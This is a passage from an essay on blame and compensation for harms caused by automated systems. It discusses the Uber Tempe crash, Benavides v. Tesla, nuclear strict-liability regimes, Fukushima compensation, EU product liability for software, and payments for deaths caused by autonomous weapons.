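to stop, or a little under three seconds' travel at that speed. An attentive driver who saw Herzberg three seconds away could therefore have stopped, and braking later would still have made the collision less severe. The NTSB found that Vasquez had been looking at her phone, and named her inattention as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for poor risk assessment and for doing little about the complacency that sets in when people supervise automation. Uber had earlier reduced the number of people in each car from two to one.

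Tempe's police chief said within days that Uber was probably not at fault. In 2019 prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation.

This case fits Elish's thesis best. The accident was sudden and public, an operator was visibly present, and only she was convicted, although Uber's engineers and managers had made decisions that contributed to the death. But she had a working brake and time to use it, and she neglected the task she had accepted. The blame was unequal because she was only partly at fault but took nearly all the punishment.

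#### Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot can steer and control the car's speed, but the driver has to keep watching. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the speed Autopilot had set. The car passed a stop sign at the end of the road and hit a parked vehicle, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

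McGee settled with the victims. They also sued Tesla, arguing that it had sold a defective system, failed to warn drivers properly and let them use Autopilot on roads for which it was not designed. Tesla blamed the driver alone. On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami divided the fault, giving McGee 67% and Tesla 33%. It put the victims' losses at about $129 million, so Tesla's share was

0.33 × $129 million ≈ $43 million

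The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, for a total of about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, so Tesla's next step would be the federal appeals court in Atlanta.

This case contradicts Elish more than it supports her, although a driver with most of the fault may look like another crumple zone. McGee could have looked up, braked or taken his foot off the accelerator, so the jury had good grounds to give him the larger share of the fault. It also found Tesla at fault, and Tesla faced by far the larger damages at trial.

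The type of proceeding may explain part of the difference from Tempe. A criminal court has to decide whether a particular defendant is guilty, and prosecutors may choose the person who is easiest to convict. A civil jury can assign each party a percentage of the fault. Those shares may still be wrong, but the jury doesn't have to blame only the person nearest the controls.

### Payment without blame

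Nuclear law has long separated compensation from blame. Under the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, the operator of a nuclear plant (the company, not the person in the control room) is liable for nuclear damage even if it did nothing wrong. Victims must show that a nuclear accident caused their loss, but not that anyone was careless. In general they can claim only from the operator, even if a supplier's faulty part caused the accident. In return, most countries cap the operator's liability. The operator must also carry insurance or other financial security.

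The American system reaches a similar result in a different way. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each large plant carries insurance, currently $500 million. The owners of all the reactors share further costs, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. For the most serious accidents, owners must give up the defence that they were not at fault.

The Fukushima accident of 2011 shows that victims can be compensated even when courts find no one criminally to blame. The plant's owner, TEPCO, has paid more than ten trillion yen in compensation, with a great deal of financial help from the state, and families could claim it without waiting for a criminal verdict. A Tokyo court acquitted three former TEPCO executives of negligence in 2019. One died in 2024, and Japan's Supreme Court upheld the acquittal of the other two in March 2025.

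The same approach would suit a learned controller in a reactor, because victims would not have to prove which weight in a network caused the accident, or that a better engineer would have noticed it. A licensed company is already liable, whether or not the controller is learned. But the rule wouldn't help the households that lost electricity in the invented case, since a needless shutdown causes no nuclear damage. They would have to rely on their contracts and ordinary law.

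Liability caps can weaken the incentive to install a safer controller. Suppose a serious accident has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year and would cost $50 billion. The expected loss is $5 million a year, so halving the risk is worth $2.5 million a year to society. If the law limits the owner's liability to $1 billion, the same improvement saves the owner only $50,000 a year in expected compensation. The owner has other reasons to avoid an accident, such as losing the plant, but regulators can't rely on liability alone. Making only the operator liable also protects the developer, who may know most about the controller's weaknesses.

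For driverless cars, it would make more sense to put this liability on the manufacturer, because private owners can't inspect the software and the manufacturer may change it overnight. The European Union's new product liability law does this in part. It covers software in products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and victims don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. They still have to prove that the product was defective, but a court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

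Weapons are a harder case. The nuclear conventions exclude damage from armed conflict, and foreign victims of an attack often can't sue the state responsible in its own courts. A weapon can also kill civilians in an attack that the laws of war permit, so governments would have to agree to pay for some lawful acts. Governments do sometimes pay without admitting legal liability, as the United States did in 1996 when it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of 248 Iranians killed on Flight 655, or about $250,000 for each victim.

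A treaty could make such payments automatic whenever an autonomous weapon killed a civilian. Families would get money without having to prove what an officer knew or why the software chose its target. But a rich army could treat the payments as a running cost, and paying would not meet Sparrow's demand that someone answer for each death. The treaty would also need independent investigators with access to the weapon's logs. Otherwise, the army that fired the weapon would decide whether it was autonomous and whether the dead were civilians.
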